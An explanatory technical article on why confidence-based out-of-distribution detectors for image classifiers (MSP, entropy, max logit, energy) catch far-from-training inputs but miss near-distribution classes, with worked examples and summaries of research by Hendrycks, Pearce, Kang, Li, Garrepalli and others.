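# Why confidence-based detectors fail on near-distribution and covariate-shifted inputs

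## What is a confidence-based detector, and what kinds of unfamiliar input does it meet?

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It assigns one of these classes even to a picture of something outside the list, because it has no other output. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch such pictures before anyone acts on the label, so that a person or a cautious fallback can take over. Inputs from the distribution or classes on which the classifier trained are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from another distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The simplest detectors, called confidence-based detectors, use only the classifier's final output and reject an input when that output shows low confidence. They do well on some unfamiliar inputs and predictably badly on others.

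### From a picture to a decision

Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and rabbit, receives a photograph of a cat as a grid of pixel values. Each layer of the network transforms the numbers it receives, and the activations of the last layer before the output are called features. The output layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums, called logits, can take any value. For this photograph, they might be 6 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for rabbit.

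The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the total:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where z(k) is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes.

The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 413.5. Cat therefore gets a probability of 0.976, and dog and rabbit share the rest.

A detector condenses these numbers into one confidence score and compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the system accepts the input and reports "cat". If it falls short, the system rejects the input. Nobody has to retrain the classifier for this, which is why the literature calls such detectors post-hoc. Four scores recur:

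- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): the largest p(k).
- Entropy: −Σ p(k) log p(k), which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.
- Max logit: the largest z(k).
- Energy score: log Σ exp(z(k)), the logarithm of the softmax denominator.

Higher entropy means a less familiar input, unlike the other scores, so a detector uses its negative. Signs also vary between papers. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines energy with a minus sign, then removes the sign for detection. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) uses the negative of the largest logit as an anomaly score. Below, higher MSP, max logit and energy scores always mean a more familiar input.

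The scores agree on easy cases but not on others. The first row below is the cat photograph, and the other two are invented examples where the scores disagree.

| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Max logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | 0.976 | 0.13 | 6 | 6.02 |
| 3, −1, −2 | 0.976 | 0.13 | 3 | 3.02 |
| 6, 6, 1 | 0.498 | 0.71 | 6 | 6.70 |

In the second row, every logit is 3 lower. MSP and entropy stay the same because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while max logit and energy both fall by 3. The logarithm of MSP exactly equals the max logit minus the energy score (in the first row, 6 − 6.02 = −0.02, and exp(−0.02) is roughly the MSP of 0.976). Liu and colleagues derived this identity and argued from it that MSP discards useful information. Their example used a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such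 as cat, ship and truck. One CIFAR-10 picture got an MSP of 1.0 and one photograph of a house number got 0.99, while their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. This is a single pair chosen to illustrate the argument, so it is weak evidence of how often the gap appears.

The third row shows a picture for which cat and dog have equal logits. MSP falls by half although the largest logit has not changed. This is label uncertainty, doubt about which known class is right, and it need not mean that the picture is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed max logit because, with a thousand classes, many of them similar, softmax spreads its probability over several similar classes and MSP is low even for ordinary inputs.

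Liu and colleagues set the detector's threshold using only ID data, so that a high fraction of known inputs pass. This fixes the rate of false alarms on familiar images but doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag unfamiliar ones, because their scores may fall on either side of the threshold.

### The 2016 baseline

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to flag both inputs that the classifier gets wrong and inputs from a different distribution. A survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treats this use of MSP as the start of research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection.

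On CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen correctly classified test picture had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen misclassified one 93% of the time. When a random CIFAR-10 test picture was compared with a random photograph from SUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, the CIFAR-10 picture had the higher MSP 95% of the time.

As a probability, though, MSP was badly misleading. The misclassified CIFAR-10 pictures had an average MSP of 80%, and the scenes averaged 72%. Random noise averaged 91% on a classifier for handwritten digits, but it was still fairly easy to detect because real digits scored even higher. The detector therefore depends on the ranking of scores, and a system that treated an MSP of 91% as a 91% chance of being correct would make mistakes.

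The same paper contains an early sign that MSP works less well when unfamiliar input resembles the training data. A network that labels parts of speech, trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, gave newspaper words a higher MSP than words from tweets 80% of the time. For words from weblogs, which Hendrycks and Gimpel noted are closer in style to newswire, the figure was 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. These results come from the small networks of 2016 and are now mainly of historical interest, but MSP is still in use. In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) describe it as a widely used baseline, both for ordinary classifiers and for those built on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts.

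### A cat, a sketch, a fox and an airplane

"Another distribution" can mean two things. Let P(x) be the distribution of inputs and P(y|x) the probability of label y given input x. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines the two changes as follows.

- Covariate shift: P(x) differs between training and test, while P(y|x) stays the same. The pictures look different and the right labels for them have not changed.
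- Semantic shift: the set of test classes and the set of training classes have no member in common, so every test picture belongs to a class with zero probability in training.

Now drop the rabbits and keep a classifier that trained only on photographs of cats and dogs. Four pictures arrive.

| Input | Known class? | What has changed | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | Yes | Nothing | ID input |
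| Pencil sketch of a cat | Yes | Appearance | Covariate-shifted ID input |
| Photograph of a fox | No | Class; it resembles the training classes | Near-OOD input |
| Photograph of an airplane | No | Class; it resembles neither training class | Far-OOD input |

If the aim is new-class detection, the detector should accept both cats and reject the fox and the airplane. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, hold that a blurry picture of a dog should still count as a dog. They use the term full-spectrum detection for tests that include such altered pictures of known classes among the inputs to accept. If the aim is failure detection, the detector should reject whatever the classifier gets wrong. It should then always reject the fox and the airplane, since "cat" and "dog" are both wrong answers, but reject the sketch only if the classifier labels it a dog.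 Researchers disagree about which aim is right.

Under either aim, the detector has only a score, without access to the second and third columns of the table. A semantic shift also changes P(x), because photographs of foxes are new images just as pencil sketches are. The sketch, the fox and the airplane are all unusual inputs, so even a score that measured unusualness perfectly would not show which of them contains a new class, and it might well rank the sketch as more unusual than the fox.

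The definitions are also imprecise. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. Its training doesn't force it to learn a finer distinction than "animal" versus "vehicle". A cat is then an unseen class according to the labels, but it could equally be an odd-looking member of a known class according to the boundary the network learned.

The line between near and far is even less clear. Genç and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, describe near-OOD samples as semantically or visually closer to the ID classes, so either kind of similarity is enough. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) requires similarity of both labels and style. For Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in class, while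 far-OOD sets also have a marked covariate shift. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) uses an algorithm to group test sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training set in CLIP's representation. The groups depend on the distance measure. When the training data was Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs, house numbers were clearly separate, but scenes and textures differed from the near sets only under measures that take classes into account.

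Zhang and colleagues use two criteria in one benchmark to separate near from far inputs. For CIFAR-10, they use content, counting other everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, they found no clear way to divide the test sets by meaning, so they grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them. They also call the near and far groups hard-OOD and easy-OOD.

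On ImageNet, the finding that detectors do worse on near sets is partly true by construction. Where the far sets also differ in style, some of a detector's good score can come from reacting to the style rather than the new class. Here, near-OOD and far-OOD refer only to how closely the unseen classes resemble the training classes, regardless of other differences in a test set.

### Counting successes and errors

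Suppose we test the cat-and-dog classifier on twenty ordinary photographs of cats and dogs and four of foxes, using MSP as the score. With two classes, MSP cannot fall below 0.5. Six of the cat and dog photographs score above 0.97, ten score between 0.85 and 0.97, three score between 0.75 and 0.85, and one blurred dog scores 0.60. The foxes' scores are given below.

| Fox's MSP | Known photographs that score higher, out of 20 | Accepted at a threshold of 0.75? |
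|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.85 | 16 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 19 | No |
| 0.52 | 20 | No |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. Calculating it requires no threshold. The known photograph scores as more familiar in 6 + 16 + 19 + 20 = 61 of the 20 × 4 = 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 76%. Chance is 50%. The 93% and 95% from 2016 were AUROC values.

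FPR@95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A threshold of 0.75 accepts nineteen of the twenty known photographs and two of the four foxes, which gives an FPR@95 of 50%.

The two measures can disagree about which detector is better. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photographs of textures, energy wrongly accepted fewer of them than MSP at the 95% threshold (52.8% against 59.3%), but its AUROC was worse (85.2% against 88.5%).

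Papers differ on whether ID or OOD counts as the positive class, and this changes what FPR@95 measures. If ID is positive, a false positive is an accepted fox, as above. If OOD is positive, a false positive is a rejected cat or dog, and the threshold must be set to reject at least 95% of the foxes. With only four foxes, that means all of them, so the threshold must lie just above 0.97. Fourteen of the twenty known photographs fall below it, which makes the FPR@95 70% for the same detector on the same twenty-four pictures.

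Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers citing one another switch between treating ID and OOD as positive without explanation. Liu and colleagues treat ID as positive, as does *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022). The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) also counted ID as positive, but in version 1.5 Zhang and colleagues count OOD as positive and use higher scores for less familiar inputs.

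From here on, ID is the positive class, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Converting an FPR@95 value published with OOD as the positive class requires the underlying scores. AUROC needs no conversion because swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out.

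## Why do softmax and logit scores catch inputs far from the training data?

A classifier's softmax and logit scores separate many unseen classes from known ones, even though ordinary training does not penalize high confidence on unfamiliar images. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p(correct class) averaged over the training set. It falls when the network gives more probability to the correct label, and images of unseen classes are not included in the average.

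In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) set out to explain why softmax confidence can detect inputs far from the training data. They collected published AUROC values for softmax confidence, which ranged from about 75% to 99%. Methods designed to measure unfamiliarity typically added only 1 to 5 points. They also collected researchers' statements that softmax confidence can't do this, including one from Pearce's own doctoral thesis.

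Pearce and colleagues attribute the ability of confidence scores to catch unfamiliar photographs to how the network's last layer arranges its classes and how the earlier layers respond to unfamiliar content. Sceptics had pointed to a small network trained on three clusters of points in a plane. Its confidence is low only in strips between the clusters and keeps rising with distance from all the data. Pearce and colleagues accept this result for the plane but argue that it is a misleading guide to photographs.

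### Where low confidence lies

Let h be the vector of an input's features. The output layer has one weight vector w(k) for each class. Leaving out an added constant called the bias, the logit of class k is

z(k) = w(k)·h = |w(k)| |h| cos θ(k),

where |h| is the length of the feature vector and θ(k) is its angle to the weight vector. A class gets a high logit when the features are strong and point in that class's direction.

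With two classes, MSP depends only on the difference between the two logits, so low-confidence inputs lie in a band along the boundary between the classes. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, the detector catches a strange input only if its features fall inside that band. A detector that estimated the density of training features would have an easier task because it could reject anything outside the clusters. Softmax confidence works well only if the low-confidence region is large and strange inputs fall into it.

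The size of the region depends on how the weight vectors spread out. Pearce and colleagues analysed an idealised case in which classes are equally frequent and their features form Gaussian clusters at a fixed distance from the origin. They proved that cross-entropy, with a penalty on large weights, is lowest when the weight vectors have equal length, the biases are zero and every pair of vectors has a cosine of −1/(K−1), where K is the number of classes. The angle between vectors is then 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Each cluster shrinks tightly around the direction of its own weight vector.

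Under similar assumptions, this arrangement also makes the low-confidence region as large as possible, at least in the linear approximation used for more than two classes. All the boundaries meet at the origin, so an input with very weak features gets nearly equal logits whichever way those features point.

Real networks come fairly close to the ideal. In the trained image classifiers that Pearce and colleagues examined, biases were small, weight vectors had similar lengths, and most angles between them were near the predicted value. The match was looser when there were many classes, because related classes such as dog breeds had weight vectors that pointed in partly similar directions.

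When class weight vectors are unevenly spaced, MSP can rise even as the features align less well with the predicted class. Pearce and colleagues showed this with three classes and two features, using weight vectors [0, 1], [−1, 0] and [1, 0], which leave the lower half of the plane empty. A feature vector of [1, 0] points in the same direction as the third weight vector and has an MSP of 0.665. Turning it about 26 degrees into the empty half, to [0.9, −0.44], raises MSP to 0.700. If the three weight vectors are 120 degrees apart instead, with the third still at [1, 0], the same turn lowers MSP from 0.69 to 0.64.

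Pearce and colleagues then tested the effect on a real detection task. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 16 features on three classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The unfamiliar inputs came from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They froze the last layer's weight vectors in several arrangements and trained the other layers. The network classified about 99.5% of the test digits correctly with every arrangement, but AUROC was high only when the frozen vectors were evenly spread or when the last layer was free to train as usual.

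This is good evidence that the arrangement matters for detection, because classification accuracy hardly changed. But it comes from three runs of a tiny network on an easy task, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is in a modern classifier.

### What the earlier layers do to strange content

Even spacing can't fully explain this, because the network in the plane also learned a well-spread last layer and its confidence still rose far from the data. In a photograph classifier, something must also move strange inputs into the low-confidence region.

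Pearce and colleagues attribute this to filtering. A convolutional layer slides small patterns of weights across the image and responds most strongly where a patch matches a pattern. Training tunes the later layers to patterns that distinguish the known classes, and information that doesn't help with this tends to drop out. A picture of something else rarely contains many of those patterns, so its features are weaker and its feature vector is shorter. The patterns it does contain rarely occur in the combination typical of any one known class, so the vector is also less closely aligned with its nearest weight vector. Pearce and colleagues saw both tendencies in ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, when they trained it on one image set and tested it on others.

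They also searched by brute force for inputs that produce high confidence. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels, trained a classifier on them and gave it more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence for each digit were noisy but all contained traces of digit-like shapes. In another experiment, they added layers to networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST and used the other set as unfamiliar input. Accuracy soon levelled off, while AUROC improved significantly in the deeper networks. That fits the filtering account, since deeper layers respond to larger parts of an image. An unfamiliar image is less likely to contain a large matching part than a small one.

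Pearce and colleagues combine the two parts in a simplified formula:

MSP = 1 / (1 + (K−1) exp(−|h| (1/(K−1) + cos θ)))

Here θ is the angle between the feature vector and the nearest weight vector. The formula assumes that the weight vectors are evenly spread and that the feature vector has a cosine of −1/(K−1) with each of them except the nearest. It also omits the weight vectors' common length, which preserves the ranking of inputs but not the probabilities. The original paper uses z for the feature vector, but z(k) already stands for a logit above.

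The table applies the formula to ten classes. The inputs are illustrative, not measurements from a network. The last two columns show the logit scores under the same assumptions.

| Input | Length of h | cos θ | MSP | Max logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Strong features, unusual combination | 10 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Weak features, usual combination | 3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
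| Far from training | 3 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

For the familiar input, the exponent is −10 × (0.111 + 0.9) = −10.11, so the second term in the denominator is only 0.0004. For the far input, the exponent is −3 × (0.111 + 0.4) = −1.53, and the term grows to 1.94. Max logit and energy fall for the same reasons as MSP, so all three scores can catch far inputs without training on such inputs.

The formula's second assumption is only approximate. With evenly spread weight vectors, the cosines between a feature vector and all the classes must add up to zero. If the nearest class has a cosine of 0.4, the other nine average −0.044, not −0.111. If those nine cosines are all set to their average, the far input's MSP falls from 0.34 to 0.30 and the familiar input's stays at 0.9996, so the familiar input still scores higher.

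### Reversion to a constant prediction

Pearce's account concerns classifiers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe a broader pattern that also covers networks that predict quantities such as a person's age. They hypothesise that as inputs drift away from the training distribution, a network's outputs move towards the best prediction it could make if it had to give the same answer for every input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this constant prediction is the frequency of each label in the training data. With ten equally common classes, it is 0.1 for each class, so MSP is also 0.1.

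The tests covered eight datasets. The shifts included corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, household objects in other visual styles, skin images from another country, and product reviews by other users. The tests used convolutional networks for images and a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, for text.

Kang and colleagues measured how far each test set had drifted by training a second model to distinguish its inputs from the training data. For images, this was a linear classifier on features from a separate network pretrained on ImageNet. The second model estimated the probability that each test input came from the test set, and the drift score was the average of these probabilities. A score of 0.5 means the model can't separate the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the original models'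 predictions generally moved closer to the constant, across different training losses and both kinds of network.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the drift score. If a test set contains only training-like images that share one distinctive feature, the second model can easily recognise the set even though the classifier would handle every image well. The problem with the Amazon review test is that they amplified the shift by keeping only the reviews that the classifier got wrong, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that wrong answers tend to have low confidence anyway.

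More important for new-class detection, the inputs in these experiments were covariate-shifted but still belonged to known classes. The results therefore support the proposed mechanism but don't directly show that it separates new classes from old ones. Confidence also fell on pictures that a full-spectrum detector should accept.

To find out why outputs revert, Kang and colleagues measured the size of the signal at each layer for rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. They took the average squared length of each layer's weighted sums, excluding biases, and divided it by the same average for training inputs. In the later layers, this ratio fell steadily as the rotation or noise increased, and the drop grew from layer to layer.

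A shrinking share of each feature vector also lay in the directions that the next layer's weights respond to most strongly. For example, if the weights are [1, 0], a feature vector of [3, 0] produces 3, while [0, 3], which has the same length, produces 0. This resembles the poorer alignment that Pearce and colleagues found in the last layer, but here it begins in earlier layers and accumulates.

Once the signal from the input has faded, the network's output depends mostly on its biases. Kang and colleagues calculated what the network would output if the input contributed nothing at a late layer, and the result was close to the constant prediction. They found the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions.

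The result does not seem to depend on normalisation, a step that rescales activations inside the network. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks without normalisation, with batch normalisation and with layer normalisation all showed similar trends.

Weaker outputs alone would explain the classifiers' behaviour, since logits near zero give nearly equal probabilities. But for networks that predict a mean and a variance, the constant solution has a high variance. Their predicted variance increased with the shift, so their outputs were moving towards the constant solution and not simply towards zero.

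Kang and colleagues support this with a theoretical result for simplified two-class networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. When these networks are very deep and wide, training pushes each layer's weights towards responding to almost a single direction. If an input's features fall outside that direction in even one layer, the final output is small. If the last layer has a bias, the training examples nearest the boundary determine it. The bias therefore approximates the constant prediction only if those examples have a mix of labels similar to that of the whole training set.

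Reversion to the constant prediction produces low MSP only when no class dominates the training labels. If 95% of the training images belong to one class, the constant prediction has an MSP of 0.95. If a network reverted to it completely, its prediction would look confident even though the input had no effect on it.

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which reversion failed. In the first, they slightly altered images of digits to make an MNIST classifier fail. These adversarial digits had longer internal feature vectors than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant.

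The second was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blur moved its predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values across the picture, moved them away and made the feature vectors longer at the layer Kang and colleagues measured. The predicted ages rose with the noise, and they suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They say they don't yet know which properties of a shift determine when, or how far, predictions revert to the constant.

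### When a far input gets high confidence

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) also proves that confidence can grow with distance from the training data. As Pearce and colleagues summarise the result, multiplying an input by a large enough number can make a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily high.

In a network without biases, doubling every input value doubles every feature and every logit. The logits 6, 2 and 1 from the cat photograph become 12, 4 and 2, and MSP rises from 0.976 to 0.9996. In the simplified formula, |h| grows while cos θ stays the same. With biases, the logits don't double exactly, but far enough out along a line from the origin, each ReLU stays on or off. The logits then change at a constant rate, so the gaps between them can keep growing.

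Pearce and colleagues reply that scaling up the data gives the wrong kind of distance for images. Pixel values have a maximum, so they can't be scaled up indefinitely. They also question whether a detector should reject a brightened digit, since it is still a digit. In two dimensions, scaling up the data is the most obvious way to produce an outlier, which is why softmax looks so bad there. They make the same point about text and audio, which also have bounded inputs.

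The reply deals with unlimited scaling but guarantees nothing for inputs within the limits. The face photographs with impulse noise were ordinary bounded images, and their features still grew. The reply also helps little when a classifier's inputs are measurements with no natural maximum.

In the preprint *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile Hein's result with Kang's. They argue that networks revert to a constant when inputs have many dimensions, when normalisation limits the activations or when softmax bounds the output. They expect predictions to diverge when a network without normalisation predicts an unbounded quantity from a few input values. In one of their examples, a small network trained to reproduce x² for x between −3 and 3 continued in nearly a straight line outside that range, so at x = 200 its output was about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

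This division explains some of the difference but doesn't settle the question for classifiers. Softmax keeps every probability at or below 1, but that limit still allows the failure Hein and colleagues described, which is a probability close to 1. Normalisation can't be essential either, since Kang and colleagues found that features shrink without it. The high dimension of the input is therefore the most plausible of the three conditions, but it doesn't guarantee reversion by itself, because adversarial digits have as many pixels as ordinary ones.

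Training data can also weaken detection, even when the classifier is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on MNIST digits mixed with artificial images that lay between two digits and had conflicting labels. The classifier should have low confidence on those images, so a low score no longer distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. AUROC against Fashion-MNIST was 84%, compared with about 94% when Pearce and colleagues used ordinary MNIST. The two figures come from different networks, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of the training data.

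An input far from the training data can also happen to contain the features the classifier uses. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three Fashion-MNIST classes, including ankle boots, and then gave it handwritten digits. It consistently labelled the digits as boots with high confidence because it had learned only enough to tell boots from the other two classes, though few people would say that a digit resembles a boot.

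Logit-based scores can also fail when the classifier has a thousand classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested ImageNet classifiers on Textures, a set of surface-pattern photographs. Every logit-based score they tried performed at about chance on the "Striped" class, and the classifiers' uncertainty on those images was indistinguishable from their uncertainty on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

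A likely reason, though only a guess, is that ImageNet includes zebras and tigers, so stripes are evidence for known classes. Li and colleagues illustrate the general point with a cat and dog classifier, which may confidently label an airplane as a cat or dog if the picture contains a feature that distinguishes the two.

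## Why does an unseen class that resembles a known one pass as known?

Confidence scores detect an unfamiliar picture when its features are weak or combine in an unusual way. A photograph of a fox may do neither, because a network that separates cats from dogs has learned patterns for fur, ears and muzzles, and a fox has most of them in a combination close to a dog's. Its feature vector is then long and points almost in the dog direction.

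The simplified formula from Pearce and colleagues shows roughly how little MSP falls in such a case. With ten classes and a feature vector of length 8 that has a cosine of 0.8 to the nearest weight vector, the exponent is −8 × (0.111 + 0.8) = −7.29, the second term in the denominator is about 0.006, and MSP is 0.994. In the earlier table, MSP was 0.9996 for the familiar input and 0.34 for the far input.

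Max logit falls further, from 9.0 for the familiar input to 6.4 for the fox, but this gap is useful only if few known pictures score as low as the fox. A half-hidden dog may also produce features of length 8 with a cosine of 0.8. Under the formula's assumptions, the dog and the fox then have the same logits, so every score computed from those logits is also the same.

Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, describes a "familiarity trap" in which a classifier tends to mistake new classes for familiar ones, with high confidence, when they are very similar to its training classes.

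### Feature overlap

Feature overlap means ID and OOD inputs land in the same region of feature space. A network can turn many different pictures into nearly the same feature vector, and training pushes two pictures apart only if their labels differ. If a picture of a dog and a picture of a fox have exactly the same feature vector, any detector that uses only the final features must give them the same score.

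Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then showed it dogs. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs. It classified about 95% of the pictures from the known classes correctly, but in a two-dimensional plot, the dogs' features lay almost entirely on top of the cats'.

Li and colleagues scored the dogs by Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, relative to the features' usual spread in each direction. The AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance.

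An unseen class can pass as a known one even if the two don't look alike to a person. In another test, Li and colleagues trained the small network LeNet-5 on only automobiles and trucks. It labelled dogs as trucks, and its MSP on the dogs was distributed almost exactly as on real trucks. The classes only need to resemble each other in the features the network has learned, and with two training classes it may have learned very few.

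These demonstrations use hand-picked classes. To estimate how much overlap worsens detection on ordinary benchmarks, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on each of five image sets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar input. They compared softmax entropy with a density estimate, which can flag anything outside the Gaussian clusters fitted to the training features.

They attributed the gain from using density instead of softmax to two faults of softmax. It extrapolates, giving high confidence to strange inputs beyond the training clusters, and it gives low confidence to some training data that is ambiguous among the known classes. They attributed the cases density still missed to feature overlap.

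| Training set | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The losses are in percentage points, and some differ by 0.1 from the gap between the rounded AUROC values. The published table gives the loss to overlap on CIFAR-10 as 0.7, which must be a misprint for 10.7, because 100 − 89.3 is 10.7 and only that value yields the published mean of 7.4. The caption also wrongly gives the main cause as softmax saturation, where so many inputs get an MSP of exactly 1 that the detector can't rank them. The table shows zero loss from saturation for these networks, and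 the paper's text, consistent with the table, gives overlap as the main cause.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between datasets. Overlap caused more of the loss than the softmax faults did on the house-number dataset and both CIFAR datasets, but less on the two datasets of small greyscale images. On Fashion-MNIST, extrapolation and ambiguity caused nearly all of the loss.

The overlap figure is also a remainder, so it includes any error in the density estimate. Pearce and colleagues tuned the mixture at length, but a better one might have moved some points out of the last column. Most of their unfamiliar inputs came from unrelated datasets, such as digits for a network trained on clothing. The main exception is CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which both contain everyday objects. The breakdown is therefore good evidence that overlap matters even for far inputs, but only indirect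 evidence of how much it matters for near ones.

### Missing information and unused information

A detector can fail on foxes because the features don't separate them from dogs, or because the score ignores the features that do. As an invented example of the second case, suppose a cat-and-dog network has three features: dog-like patterns, cat-like patterns and redness of coat. The dog class has weights (1, −1, 0) and the cat class (−1, 1, 0), since colour doesn't help to tell cats from dogs. A grey dog with features (5, 1, 0) and a fox with features (5, 1, 3) both get a dog logit of 4 and a cat logit of −4. MSP, entropy, max logit and energy are computed from the logits alone, so they are identical for the two animals although their features differ.

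A detector that used the features directly could respond to the redness, but only if there were grounds for giving redness much weight. If the training dogs ranged from grey to red, a redness of 3 would not be unusual. If the network had never learned a redness feature, both animals would have the features (5, 1), and no choice of weights could separate them.

Li and colleagues tried to measure both problems on ImageNet. They took features from two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The unfamiliar pictures came from Textures, the species photographs of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, whose classes do not overlap with the thousand training classes. For each combination of network and dataset, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the features, on both ID and OOD examples. They then tested it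 on examples not used in training.

A real detector has no OOD examples to learn from, so Li and colleagues treat the probe's performance as an upper bound for all feature-based detectors. On the harder test sets, even the probe could not cleanly separate known from unknown classes. They use the term "irreducible error" for the gap between the probe's AUROC and 100%.

They then tested how much irrelevant directions in feature space hurt detection with Mahalanobis distance. They computed the directions in which the combined ID and OOD features vary most, kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and chose whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap to the probe, so their features already contained most of the information that the full distance had failed to use.

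But choosing the directions required the OOD inputs, and the choice did not carry over to other OOD inputs. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD made detection significantly worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Someone who doesn't know which new classes will appear can't choose the directions in advance. The gain is also somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues picked the best of four settings on the same data they scored.

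"Irreducible" is too strong a word for a result from a linear probe. Suppose a single feature is −1 or +1 for known inputs, in equal numbers, and 0 for unseen ones. A linear probe can only rank inputs by increasing or decreasing value, so its AUROC is 50%, even though distance from zero separates the two groups perfectly.

The best score computable from features h is the ratio p(h | ID) / p(h | OOD), which compares how common h is among known and unknown inputs. A linear probe matches this score only when a weighted sum of the features ranks inputs in the same order. Apart from sampling error, the probe's error is therefore at least as large as the error of the best possible score on these features. A detector could also use earlier layers or the image itself, which retain more detail.

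Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, used a nonlinear probe, a random forest that combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees. He trained ResNet-34 on six CIFAR-10 classes and kept four as unknown, then repeated the experiment with 80 known and 20 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. He trained the forest on examples of both known and unknown classes. In a further test, he also trained the network on all the classes before using the forest.

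Garrepalli also trained networks to both classify each image and reconstruct it from its features. The table gives AUROC for ordinary training on both datasets and for training with reconstruction on CIFAR-10.

| Score or probe | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with reconstruction | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 73.4% | 73.8% | 67.5% |
| Max logit | 77.6% | 78.7% | 71.7% |
| Forest on the same features | 90.5% | 98.3% | 78.9% |
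| Forest on features trained with all classes | 98.7% | 99.7% | 80.9% |

On CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, the forest scored about 13 points higher than max logit using the same features. The gap reflects information that is in the features but doesn't show up in the logits. Training the network on all ten classes added another 8 points, which roughly measures how much information the ordinary features had lost.

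The reconstruction column separates the two problems even more clearly. With the added reconstruction task, the features kept nearly all the information the forest needed, yet max logit gained only about one point. Richer features alone do little for a score that is computed from them with the same class weights.

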